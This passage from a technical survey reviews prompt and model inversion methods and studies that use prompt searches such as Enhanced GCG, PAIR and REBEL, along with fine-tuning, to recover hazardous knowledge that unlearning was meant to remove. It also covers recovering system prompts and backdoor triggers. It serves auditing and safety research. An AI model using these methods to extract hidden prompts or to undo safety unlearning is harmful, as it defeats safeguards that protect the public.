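Each difference is a linear equation in the D unknown numbers of h, and D independent equations determine all of them, so the probabilities of the remaining tokens add no information. Nazir and colleagues estimate that for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 probabilities therefore contain the same information as all 100,277. They also don't need to know the weights, because the inverter can learn to interpret whatever linear transformation of h the differences provide.

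Using probabilities from up to 64 output tokens, PILS exactly recovered 51.1% of held-out instructions to Llama 2 Chat, about twice the best earlier result. On requests for computer code, which it had not been trained on, PILS exactly recovered 60.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. The later tokens help because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, PILS could recover the word "afraid" only after Llama had written "fear".

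PILS is less reliable on prompts and models unlike those it was trained on. It recovered only 13.0% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpful and harmful requests. It scored only 34 to 38 out of 100 on system prompts, compared with 88.9 on ordinary instructions, using a measure that combines the share of true tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that are true. Nazir and colleagues also tested the Llama 2 inverter on Mistral 7B, a different company's model. It scored 37.7, well below the 61.0 of an inverter that reads only text.

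Asking a model to reveal its prompt sometimes works better than PILS. On the original Llama 2, which has no chat training and tends to repeat its context word for word, the best of several handwritten requests recovered 64.5% of the conversation prompts, compared with 35.4% for PILS.

### Every prompt has its own hidden state

PILS works from hidden states, and a theorem explains why these can contain so much information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers standard language models with smooth internal functions that start from random weights and are trained by gradient descent for a finite number of steps.

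The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the hidden state that a model with weights θ computes for s, and consider

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide when g(θ) = 0. Because every part of the model is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), g is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. There are finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, so the probability that any pair of them collides is also zero. A step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights with volume onto a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions.

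The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of 100,000 real prompts in six models, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, meaning no two prompts had the same hidden state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found none after rounding the models' internal values to eight bits, but found some at four bits.

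Since every prompt produces unique hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does this one token at a time. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps it and moves to the second position. It uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first. SipIt recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, taking 28 seconds each on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It needs the hidden state at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

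Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, instead optimise a free embedding vector at each position and convert it to a token only at the end. Their method recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts but is much slower than SipIt, taking about 31 seconds per token at its most accurate setting, compared with 0.65. Its advantage for research is that the person running the search can recognise a failure without knowing the original prompt. When every token is right, the recovered prompt reproduces the hidden states almost perfectly, whereas one wrong token makes the accumulated error about ten billion times larger.

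Different prompts can still produce the same text. When Nikolaou and colleagues' paper appeared, thousands of people on X posted screenshots of ChatGPT giving the same answer to different prompts, mistakenly treating this as a refutation of the theorem. *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post named after the paper, explains the confusion using prompts that ask for a yes or no answer. There are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts and only two permitted answers, so a huge number of prompts must share an answer. Their hidden states still differ. One prompt might give "yes" a probability of 0.60 and another 0.61, but greedy decoding outputs "yes" for both and discards the difference.

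The theorem also doesn't establish what a model has learned, because it applies even to an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about Norland, yet its hidden states would identify a prompt that mentions Vell Harbour. If auditors train a probing classifier on hidden states, a powerful enough probe could therefore extract anything that follows from the prompt, whether or not the audited model computed it.

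### Searching for the exact prompt

An inverter has to learn from millions of examples and tends to output prompts like those it trained on. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for each prompt separately, using white-box access. Its algorithm, SODA, represents each position in the prompt as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. In the toy model, a mixture of 70% "capital" and 30% "map" has the embedding 0.7 × (0.8, 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.62, 0.62). The weights can change smoothly, so the search can follow the gradient, much as with a soft prompt. At every step, SODA also takes the token with the largest weight at each position and checks whether this hard prompt gives the right output.

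Two further features were crucial to SODA. It slightly shrinks the numbers behind the weights at each step, so that no token dominates too early, and it regularly clears the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. Without the shrinking, its success rate fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.

The main tests used random sequences of tokens as prompts, and SODA received the model's full list of probabilities for one output token. The table shows the percentage of prompts SODA recovered exactly.

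| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million parameters) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (85 million) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 99.9 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | 100.0 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

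Longer prompts are much harder to recover. Model size alone doesn't determine the difficulty, since GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as a model one-eighteenth its size. The Qwen models have about three times as many tokens in their vocabularies as GPT-2 XL, which may partly explain why they are harder to invert. On TinyStories, the next-best method recovered 19.7% of prompts and GCG recovered 11.8%.

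SODA recovered ordinary language more easily than random tokens. It recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories like those in the model's training data, and 87.6% of prompts from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it found some prompts as long as 17 tokens. It recovered none of 5,000 prompts of 15 to 24 tokens containing invented personal details, although it got 139 of the private tokens right, less than 1% of the total.

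All these results depend on the probabilities. If SODA has only the output text y, it can do no better than minimise

Φ(x′) = Σᵢ [maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)]

Each term compares the most likely token with the one that should appear. For the target "Vell Harbour", the prompt "Norland map" scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 on the first token and zero on the second. "Norland capital" scores zero on both, as does every other prompt that produces the target, so the search can't use the score to identify the original prompt.

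Skapars and colleagues tested how often SODA finds a working prompt that is not the original, using prompts of at most three tokens. With one token of output text, 98.2% of the prompts it found were wrong in this sense. The share fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens, 15.0% with 25 and zero with 50. The first figure is so high because one output token can convey at most 16 bits, while a random three-token prompt from TinyStories' vocabulary of 50,257 carries about 47. Even with 100 tokens of text, SODA recovered only 16.7% of the prompts. When it had the full probabilities, it found no wrong prompts.

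A recovered prompt that differs from the original still makes the model produce the target output, so it is not a false positive in the sense used for capabilities.

Skapars and colleagues suggest using SODA to check accusations that a company's model wrote something harmful. A match on the full probabilities would be strong evidence that it did. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so they also argue that a failed search of that length gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produces the output. This doesn't follow, because the confidence also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search would lower an initial 50% chance to 9%, and an initial 90% chance to 47%. They acknowledge elsewhere that a failed search is ambiguous, since the prompt may have a different length or the search may have missed it.

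SODA also recovered six backdoor triggers exactly as an attacker would have planted them, but it worked from the probabilities the model gave when the trigger was present. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor triggered would not have those probabilities.

### Language models that run backward

Another way to get from an output to a prompt is to train a language model to write from right to left. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, with two and seven billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens of text in reverse order. Given a sentence about why Mike gave up his job to start a business, LEDOM wrote a backstory in which he had a good job but didn't want to do it for the rest of his life.

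The text LEDOM writes to precede a given ending comes from its own training. When Yin and colleagues gave it a closing line that congratulated the reader on learning to make drugs, it wrote detailed instructions to go before that line. This is evidence about LEDOM, but it doesn't show whether a different model contains the same information. Running LEDOM's text through that model wouldn't settle the question, because the instructions would already be in the prompt. *PTP* comes closer to what an auditor needs because it trains its reverse model on the audited model's own outputs, much like the investigators described earlier.

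Reverse models are also biased towards ordinary prompts. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a prompt x given an output y is

P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y)

so a reverse model prefers prompts that are common in its training text, P(x), as well as prompts that make the output likely, P(y | x). Suppose a secret trigger produces the output 99% of the time but appears in text with a probability of 10⁻¹². An ordinary question produces it only 0.1% of the time but has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The reverse model will consider the ordinary question about 1,000 times more likely. This is sensible for guessing what a typical user wrote, and unhelpful for finding a rare input that unlocks hidden behaviour. Skapars and colleagues suspect that trained inverters are poor at finding triggers for this reason.

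Their own comparison shows how much an inverter gains from learning what prompts usually look like. They trained one inverter on children's stories and another on random tokens, then tested both on new stories, using 25 tokens of output text from the same model. The inverter trained on stories recovered 29.4% of the prompts exactly, and the one trained on random tokens recovered 1.5%.

### Rebuilding faces from a classifier

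Researchers tried to recover training data by inversion, a technique called model inversion, long before they tried to recover prompts. In the first example, from 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of a blood thinner. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended the idea to face recognition. A face classifier takes a photograph and gives a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognize. The attack started with a person's name and adjusted an image to raise the score for that name.

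Viewers could match the resulting faces to the right people more often than chance, but *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) describes the faces as blurry and hardly recognisable. The results tended to be worse for more complex networks. Most arrangements of pixels don't look like anything, so a search that can choose any of them can raise the score without producing a face.

Zhang and colleagues therefore searched inside a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture, and a discriminator, D, which scores how realistic the picture looks. They trained the GAN on public photographs of faces and then looked for the z that minimises

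−D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z))

where C is the classifier's confidence that the picture shows the target person and λ is a weight, which they set to 100. The first term keeps the picture realistic and the second makes it resemble the target, at least to the classifier. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the result with the highest confidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, this improved the identification of reconstructed faces by about 75% over earlier work.

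The generator makes the results much harder to interpret, because it produces a convincing face whatever the classifier has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises one man entirely by his red hair and round glasses. The search will find a face with red hair and round glasses, and the generator will add a nose, a mouth and a chin based on what it learned about other people. The picture will look like a photograph of a real person, but probably not of that man. Zhang and colleagues made sure that nobody in the public photographs used to train the generator was also in the classifier's training data. The generator therefore couldn't reproduce a target's face from its own training data, but it could still add features that the classifier hadn't learned.

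### Scoring the reconstructions

Researchers usually judge such pictures with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the first. They count the attack as a success if the second classifier also identifies the target person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that this test accepts many pictures that look nothing like the target.

They attribute this to the search finding patterns that influence the classifier but not people. A second classifier trained for the same task on the same photographs is likely to respond to the same patterns. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when their search exploited the network they used to judge toxicity.

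Ho and colleagues re-scored 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data by using Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model, to check whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. They first tested Gemini on pairs of real photographs, and it classified 93.8% of the matching pairs and 4.4% of the non-matching pairs as the same person. The table gives some of the success rates for the reconstructions.

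| Attack | Private photographs | Photographs used to train the generator | Second classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA (other people) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The two IFGMI rows use the same attack on the same type of classifier, and only the generator's training pictures differ. FFHQ contains photographs of ordinary people, while MetFaces contains faces from museum artworks. With MetFaces, Gemini accepted fewer reconstructions than it did real photographs of the wrong person, so there is no sign that the attack recovered anyone's appearance. The second classifier still reported success almost three-quarters of the time. The drop in Gemini's acceptances between the two rows shows that the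 outcome depends heavily on the generator. It doesn't prove that FFHQ supplied the likenesses in the row above, because a generator trained on paintings may be unable to produce the faces the classifier learned.

The other rates are far above 4.4%, so many of the attacks seem to reveal something real. But none of the 27 reached 80%, even where the standard test gave more than 90%.

As a control, Ho and colleagues also compared the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected with an equal number of real photographs of unrelated people, to whom they gave FaceScrub names at random. The second classifier matched 89.0% of the rejected reconstructions to the target name, but only 0.9% of the photographs. This control is weaker than it looks. The search had selected the reconstructions because the first classifier gave them the target's name, whereas the photographs had passed no such test. A fairer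 comparison would use real photographs of strangers whom the first classifier mistakes for the target.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

Unlearning can expose the data it is supposed to remove. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack called unlearning inversion, in which the attacker has two versions of an image classifier, one from before a person's data was deleted and one from after.

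A very small classifier shows why an attacker can recover a deleted image from the change in a model's weights. Suppose it multiplies an image's two pixels by two weights and adds the results to get a score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then a multiple of the image. If the deleted image was (0.2, 0.9) and unlearning took one gradient step, the weights might change by (0.01, 0.045). The second change is 4.5 times the first, as with the pixels, so the attacker can work out the image except for its overall brightness.

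In a deep network the relationship is less direct, so the attacker has to search for the deleted image. The attacker treats the difference between the two sets of weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient, then adjusts a trial image until its gradient points in the same direction. An attacker who can see only the two models' outputs may still be able to infer the deleted image's label by checking which class's confidence score drops the most.

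A successful attack does not show that unlearning failed. The attack can still work when the new model has lost every trace of the image, because the old model retains some. Even retraining from scratch without the image, the most thorough form of deletion, leaves a difference between the two versions that may reveal the image. Auditors looking for a hidden capability need to know what the altered model can do by itself.

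### Which methods can reveal a hidden capability

An inversion is evidence of a hidden capability only if the recovered information must have come from the audited model's weights. When SipIt recovers a prompt, the information comes from the prompt itself, and SipIt would recover it just as well from a model with random weights. Unlearning inversion gets its information by comparing the model with the older one. Both methods are relevant to privacy, but they don't show what a model can do.

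The information in a reconstructed face comes partly from the classifier and partly from the generator. A likeness that passes a reliable test is good evidence that the classifier learned something about the person's appearance. But to check a developer's claim to have removed someone from a face-recognition system, it is easier to show the system new photographs of that person and see whether it recognises them.

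Recovering a prompt can help an auditor indirectly. It may show that the prompt behind an alarming output contained the answer, so the output is no longer evidence of hidden knowledge, or it may uncover a strange phrase that the auditor can test as a trigger. But auditors need an output that someone has already seen, preferably with its probabilities, so they can't use this method to find a capability that has never appeared.

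## Prompt search on language models that were made to forget

The developer of an unlearned model has said what knowledge should be gone, so the auditor can take questions with known answers and search for a prompt that brings the answers back, without waiting for an alarming output. Ideally, the auditor would also compare the model with one retrained without the unwanted text. But Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that such a model is rarely available.

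### How RMU disrupts a question

Much of the evidence comes from a public version of Zephyr-7B altered by representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP benchmark. RMU trains a few early layers to scramble the model's internal values when a prompt turns to a hazardous subject. It minimises

L = mean over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

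Here h(t) is the altered model's internal values at token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u is fixed random noise, c sets its size, and α is a weight. The first term pushes the altered model's values at every hazardous token towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps its values on ordinary text close to the original model's.

Łucki and colleagues found that after a word the model treats as hazardous, RMU's noise carries over to all later tokens and the model writes gibberish. The RMU model answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr and 25% for guessing.

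Earlier researchers had reported that GCG could not undo RMU. Standard GCG adds its tokens after the question, by which point the hazardous words have already triggered the noise. Łucki and colleagues also warn that standard GCG works poorly when a model's internal values are noisy, so its failure can make this kind of unlearning look more thorough than it is.

### A prefix fitted to six questions

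Their own version, Enhanced GCG, searches for a prefix, which the model reads before the question. The aim is to stop the model from recognising the subject as hazardous. They chose six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong. The target for each was the first ten tokens of the original model's response. The search also tried to make the unlearned model's internal values match the original's, by minimising

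L_rep = average over layers and tokens of ‖a − b‖²

where a and b are the two models' values when both read the same text, including the current prefix. Łucki and colleagues normally compared the models over the next 25 tokens of the original's response. For RMU, they included the question itself, compared only the three altered layers, and gave the earliest tokens up to twice the weight.

A single prefix raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. This added about 300 correct answers on the 1,273-question test and recovered about 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The table compares this with two attacks that change the model, and with results for negative preference optimisation (NPO) and ordinary refusal training.

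| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Prefix from Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one direction from each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy. As with the refusal-trained model, the examples were about general biology and did not overlap with the hazardous material, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the weights.

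Some of the prefixes worked only when the question was formatted as a chat conversation, and others only when it wasn't. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 51.4% with the formatting and 31.2% without it.

### Could the prefix have contained the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that the prefix may have supplied the answers. They estimate that 100 tokens can hold 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). That is just above the roughly 1,430 bits needed to store the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 questions, at 2 bits per answer.

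This calculation overstates how much the prefix would have to carry, because a model that knows nothing still guesses a quarter of the answers correctly. A prefix containing 520 answers would leave 780 questions to luck, which would add another 195 correct answers. The total of 715 is 55% of 1,300, and the prefix would need only 1,040 bits. A code that tolerates errors can do better still. For four equally likely answers and an error rate e, the least information needed per question is

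2 − H(e) − e · log₂ 3, where H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂ (1 − e)

With e = 0.45, this is 2 − 0.993 − 0.713 = 0.294 bits per question, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions. The prefix could therefore hold about four times the information needed, and possibly more, since Łucki and colleagues set 100 tokens as a minimum length.

So the objection is stronger than Feng and colleagues' own figures suggest, but only as a statement about capacity. A blank notebook has room for the answers to an exam, but someone still has to write them in. The search could put into the prefix only what it had access to. It saw six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and never scored a prefix on the other 1,267. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes this precise:

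I(prefix; other answers) ≤ I(everything the search used; other answers)

The search used the six questions, the unlearned model and the original model. If the unlearned model still contained the other answers, the audit has found hidden knowledge. Otherwise, those answers must have come from the six questions or the original model.

The prefix could have captured something general about the test from the six questions, such as a habit of the question writers, but probably not enough for 300 more correct answers. The original model is harder to rule out as the source, because it could answer most of the questions and its internal values guided every step of the search. But those values were computed from only six questions, so it is difficult to see how they could reveal the answers to hundreds of others. A negative control would be better evidence than this argument. An auditor could run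 Enhanced GCG on a model that had never learned the material, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, using a model that had learned it as the guide.

Two of Łucki and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the RMU model had kept the knowledge. In the first, they averaged each layer's internal values for hazardous prompts, subtracted a comparison average, and removed the resulting direction from the values as the model ran. This restored all the lost accuracy when the comparison average came from the original model. Accuracy was still 52.5% to 54.6% when they instead used the unlearned model's values for Wikipedia text or general exam questions. They did not use the original model in those runs or fit the directions to any answers.

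In the second experiment, the researchers broke up words in the questions with spaces and stray characters. Accuracy improved greatly when they placed these in the words that triggered the noise, but changed little when they spread them evenly through the text. They chose where to place them by how strongly each token's internal values pointed in the noise direction, without using the correct answer.

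### Testing injection on a second model

Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that a prefix can inject knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it memorised the answers, and fitted an Enhanced GCG prefix to that copy using seven of the questions. When they placed the prefix before questions to the ordinary Llama model, which had not trained on the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

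They interpret the rise as injected knowledge, but the experiment doesn't rule out better elicitation of knowledge the ordinary model already had. That model scored well above 25% without help, so it had some of this knowledge, and a small model can lose marks by handling the format badly. The search scored the prefix only on its effect on seven questions, so it did not favor prefixes that encoded the other answers, even though the copy contained them.

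Fitting a prefix to the ordinary model, with the same seven questions, would have shown how much of the gain came from elicitation. Fitting another prefix to a copy trained on wrong answers would also have helped. If injection explains the result, that prefix should steer the ordinary model towards the wrong answers. If it raised the ordinary model's accuracy just as much, something other than injection must explain the gain.

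Feng and colleagues have better evidence that fine-tuning can create false positives. They turned TOFU's invented biographies into multiple-choice questions and tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on questions about other invented people. Its training data could not have included those people, so the improvement must have come from patterns in how the questions were written. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

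This weakens some of the evidence from fine-tuning, but probably not the result from ten examples, because for RMU, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary passages, which contain no multiple-choice patterns to learn. Feng and colleagues also cite 62.4% after fine-tuning on five retained examples, but in Łucki and colleagues' table, that figure comes from five examples of the material the model was meant to forget. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the 61.6%.

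### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

The 53.9% measures only how often the model gave the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. When Feng and colleagues had the model write out its answers with the Enhanced GCG prefix, only 26.3% were correct. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a written answer has no fixed 25% chance level. Feng and colleagues nevertheless say the prefix did little to improve written answers.

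The scores can differ. Suppose the toy model must choose Norland's capital from four cities, and it gives the letters probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. If the first letter stands for Vell Harbour, the model gets full marks, although the right answer is only slightly more probable than the next one. If asked the question without options, the model might name a different city.

The same problem affects fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues also scored each option by the average log-probability of its words,

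(1/|a|) · log p(a | q)

where q is the question without the lettered options and |a| is the number of tokens in answer a. Fine-tuning brought accuracy by letter back to about the original level, but accuracy by this measure did not recover in the same way, especially after NPO. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a comparison of 12 unlearning methods, also recommends testing written answers, since models that choose the same letter can behave very differently when they have to write.

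Łucki and colleagues had similarly found that some prefixes made the RMU model produce normal conversation about hazardous subjects, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that scored best did not always restore normal conversation. Their result is therefore good evidence that the model could still identify many correct answers, but much weaker evidence that a user could get it to explain them, an ability that matters more for misuse.

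### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the attack can't supply the answers. They begin with a strict definition. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

After a model has fully unlearned a fact, its weights should contain no information about which answer was true. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had fully unlearned the date should not be predictably different.

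To estimate this, they collect facts that can't be worked out from one another and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. If the model has only learned to withhold this type of fact, retraining should make it stop withholding the test facts too. If the information is gone, relearning the date of one event, for example, won't help the model give the date of another.

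They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to Llama 3 8B, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, which is 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

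Their negative control used random birth years for people with random names. They took a model that had never seen this data, retrained it on some of the people, and tested it on the rest. Its best score across many combinations of settings was 31.2%, not far above 25%, so retraining taught the model very little about the missing answers.

They also built a positive control, a model known to contain the information. They taught it random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to conceal some of the years. Accuracy on the concealed years fell to 35%. Retraining on some of the concealed years raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

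The birthday experiment also produced the main exception. When a model learned the birth years through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing would give at least 25%, so these methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief final stage of training are easier to erase than those learned in the main stage. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts to a finished model, could make unlearning methods look better than they are.

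This test is better controlled than a prompt search, but it estimates whether the information is in the weights without finding an input that reveals it. It also needs facts that are independent of one another, which are hard to find for a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger applied it to the public RMU version of Zephyr and recovered most of the lost accuracy. This result makes it more likely that Łucki and colleagues' prefix drew on knowledge the model still had.

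### Prompts compared with changes to the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a much larger scale. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight methods at different strengths, and added one public model. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt search, including GCG and AutoPrompt, and six kinds of tampering. Tampering here covers fine-tuning, deleting weights and altering internal values, and includes soft prompts. Every prompt had to work across the whole test, and the prompt searches used 64 questions that were left out of the scoring. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the methods.

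| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt search | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM, which imitates a novice's answers | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR, which trains against tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge it targeted, but tampering brought most of it back. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt search. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as the UK AI Safety Institute's unpublished prompt attacks on 60 of the 65. TAR held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

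Some of the fine-tuning used the text that the models were supposed to forget, so it may have taught them some of the answers again. But this probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because accuracy recovered so quickly. On six of the eight methods, a single update from 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

In the first row of the table, the best prompt raised the original model's score by five points, even though that model had nothing to recover. A gain of that size in an unlearned model is therefore not a sign of hidden knowledge. Prompt searches can also improve elicitation in a model that nobody has altered, which is the alternative explanation for the transfer experiment by Feng and colleagues.

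### Repeating the search in 2026

Che and colleagues' best prompt raised the RMU model's accuracy by only eight points, while Łucki and colleagues gained 24. The two teams tested different models, and Łucki and colleagues had tailored their search to RMU. But Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, also found a much smaller effect when they ran Enhanced GCG on the same public model Łucki and colleagues had used, the RMU version of Zephyr. They reached 36.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% in the original experiment, and don't explain the gap. It might be due to chance in the search or to the prefixes' sensitivity to formatting. Whatever the cause, one run of Enhanced GCG is a poor guide to how well the best possible prompt would work.

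They also wrote 100 safe questions per subject that were close to the hazardous material, to see how much legitimate knowledge unlearning had destroyed. These are some of their results for biology:

| Model and method | Hazardous questions | With Enhanced GCG | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | – | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 47% |
| Llama 3, original | 69.1% | – | 100% |
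| Llama 3, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| Llama 3, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| Llama 3, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO, and OrthoGrad is meant to make a model forget without disturbing what it should retain. Before the attack, the three unlearned Llama models were almost indistinguishable. Enhanced GCG then recovered most of the lost accuracy in two of them and very little in the RMU model.

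Diamant and colleagues count this as a strength of RMU, but the last column suggests that the RMU version of Llama may resist the search because RMU damaged the model more broadly. It did no better than guessing on safe biology questions, and its accuracy on a broad exam fell from 60% to 40%. The low scores on safe questions also make the successful searches harder to interpret, since some of what a prefix brings back could be ordinary biology that RMU or another method had disrupted by accident.

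One of their simplest tests gives some of the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge. They placed solved questions before each hazardous question, without optimising anything. This did nothing on most models, but on the ELM version of Zephyr, solved biology questions from school and college exams raised accuracy from 26.6% to 55.8%. Solved questions from the hazardous test itself raised it only to 39.7%, although they should have helped more if the examples worked by supplying relevant facts.

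In a method called PAIR, one language model writes and refines prompts for another. Diamant and colleagues found that the model writing the prompts sometimes put the answer in the introduction to the question. They could detect this by checking whether the response merely repeated the prompt. The model also gave subtler hints, such as describing the process that the question asked about, and they found no reliable way to screen these out. They left PAIR out of the final results.

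This problem is more serious in *REBEL*, by Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), because the attacking model receives the correct answer from the start. It writes up to 4,220 prompts for each question, keeps those that come closest to producing the answer, and revises them. It succeeded on 93% of 100 WMDP biology questions with one unlearned version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues measured the original model's accuracy at 70% on a larger set of questions. Unlearning can't have added knowledge, so at least part of the 93% probably comes from the search, through hints in the prompt or from choosing the best of thousands of attempts.

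On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues recovered up to 60% of the answers, compared with 45% from 1,000 repeated samples. They argue that no prompt should reliably recover information a model has truly forgotten. However, a prompt that contains the information can easily do so. They checked by hand that responses scored as leaks contained the answer, but this doesn't show whether the model remembered the answer or took it from the prompt. Running the same search on a model that had never trained on TOFU would help distinguish the two.

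*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) also reports high average success rates on TOFU, about 80% for role-playing prompts and 70% for rewordings. The test covered only two invented authors, or 40 questions, and a language model judged the answers. Here too, testing a model that had never encountered these authors would show how much of the 80% came from memory.

### Newer methods and better controls

Papers that propose newer unlearning methods often test them with prompt attacks. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) changes only selected layers, and reports that jailbreak prompts increased the amount of remembered text for every method it tested, including its own. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) alters internal values while the model is running. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy stayed at or below 0.25% after both prompt attacks and further fine-tuning.

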